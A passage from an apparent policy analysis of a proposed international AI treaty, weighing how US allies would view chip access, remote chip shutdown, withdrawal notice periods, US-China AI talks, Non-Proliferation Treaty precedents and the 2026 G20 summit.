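**Access to compute.** The draft treaty creates a presumption that members may buy AI chips from one another, but technical staff would still have to approve each transfer. An ally could ask for more, such as delivery of an agreed number of chips before it gave anything up. A visible benefit like this might also make the agreement easier to defend to voters. But AI chips last only a few years, so a single delivery would only postpone the ally's dependence.

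The draft may also make that dependence worse. Its list of possible verification methods includes a way for the council to switch chips off remotely if the council cannot verify how their owners are using them. European governments already fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" against them. Under the treaty the United States could not use the switch without China's agreement, but American allies might not be reassured by having to rely on China to restrain the United States.

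An agreement would be harder for a later president to undo if the Senate approved its ratification by a two-thirds vote and Congress passed a separate law to carry it out. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such a law. Congress passed one in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out an agreement on the ozone layer.

The difficulty is getting both American parties to agree. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. If other Democrats adopt that position while Republicans follow Trump in opposing international rules, allies would have to expect the American position to change with each president. A treaty that both parties supported would reassure them much more than a stricter one that only Democrats wanted.

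Finke's four-month notice period for exit would affect the United States and its allies very differently. Its length is based partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, and is meant to let members stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up. The United States hosts most of the world's AI compute and could resume large training runs almost as soon as its notice expired, while a German company might first have to wait years for a grid connection.

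Allies would therefore want the states with the most compute to give longer notice. New START, an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months' notice, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Four months would be shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements in one study that Finke cites. Longer notice gives an ally time to prepare, especially if inspections continue until the last day, but it cannot prevent a president from withdrawing, and the United States has left the Paris agreement twice despite the required year's notice.

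None of these terms would make the United States more popular, though shared decisions and visible benefits could make working with it less politically damaging for allied governments. Allies' doubts about the agreement's support within the United States are the hardest to remove, because that support depends on politicians who have not yet been elected. An ally might therefore accept a demanding agreement only in stages, giving up more after each American election that leaves the agreement in place.

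### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The only current negotiations between the two leading AI powers are much more modest. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the official Chinese text used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

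Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that the two leaders had also agreed on basic safety rules, but gave no details of them.

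Allies cannot check an unwritten promise. The United States and China also remain rivals. The American rule on Chinese customers of foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Yet Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. Dutch officials under American pressure to further restrict ASML's business in China may see that as another case of Washington sparing its own exporters.

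A real agreement between the United States and China could reassure allies by removing the fear that China would race ahead while they held back. The two rivals would also watch each other closely. Allies would not have to rely on Washington's word alone, because China would have both the motive and the intelligence services to detect American cheating. That protection would fail if both governments wanted to relax the limits at the same time.

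The main danger for allies is that Washington and Beijing might settle matters that affect them without consulting them. Trump and Xi discuss AI at the same meetings as tariffs, farm goods, rare earths and Taiwan. A president who wanted a trade deal could offer a change in chip controls that Dutch or Japanese companies would have to accept. Allies faced a similar danger at Reykjavik in 1986, when President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles. Reagan had not consulted the allies that American missiles helped to protect, and Prime Minister Thatcher flew to the United States the next month to seek assurances.

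The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the best guide to how allies would respond to binding limits on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty in 1967. Many West German politicians objected that it would make their country permanently inferior and that inspectors might steal industrial secrets. West Germany and Italy also opposed a treaty with no end date.

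The allies won some changes. President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection, although the treaty did not require it, and the final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue the treaty. West Germany and Japan both joined after the superpowers had reached their agreement, but they took years to do so. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. Both had American nuclear protection, which made it easier to go without nuclear weapons of their own.

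A similar process would be slow for AI. If allies took six years to ratify and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could then match today's AI abilities with less than a seven-hundredth of the training operations. A compute limit set at the start of that period could be far too high by the end. Governments in a hurry would have more reason to impose rules on allies than to negotiate with them.

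There is little evidence of how allied governments view the new dialogue. The clearest alarm in November was about Ukraine, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Kyiv was seriously concerned that the three might discuss the war without Ukrainians present, and the prospect drew comparisons with the 1945 Yalta conference, according to a CNN report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Ukraine's survival was at stake, so its reaction is a poor measure of how Japan or the Netherlands would respond to talks on AI, but it does show why a government might fear even a meeting that produced no agreement.

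Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of major economies. The summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at a resort owned by Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington saw the summit partly as a setting for that meeting. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI among the summit's three main subjects, but with an emphasis on innovation. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), a White House official said that the United States would urge members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

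Several American allies will therefore be present while the two leading powers talk, but the host does not want the group to build an institution that could give those allies a vote. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and could try to change that. An official told Reuters that Britain's priorities could be public debt, development banks, private investment and reform of the international financial system, according to a report relayed by the Greek site My Portal.
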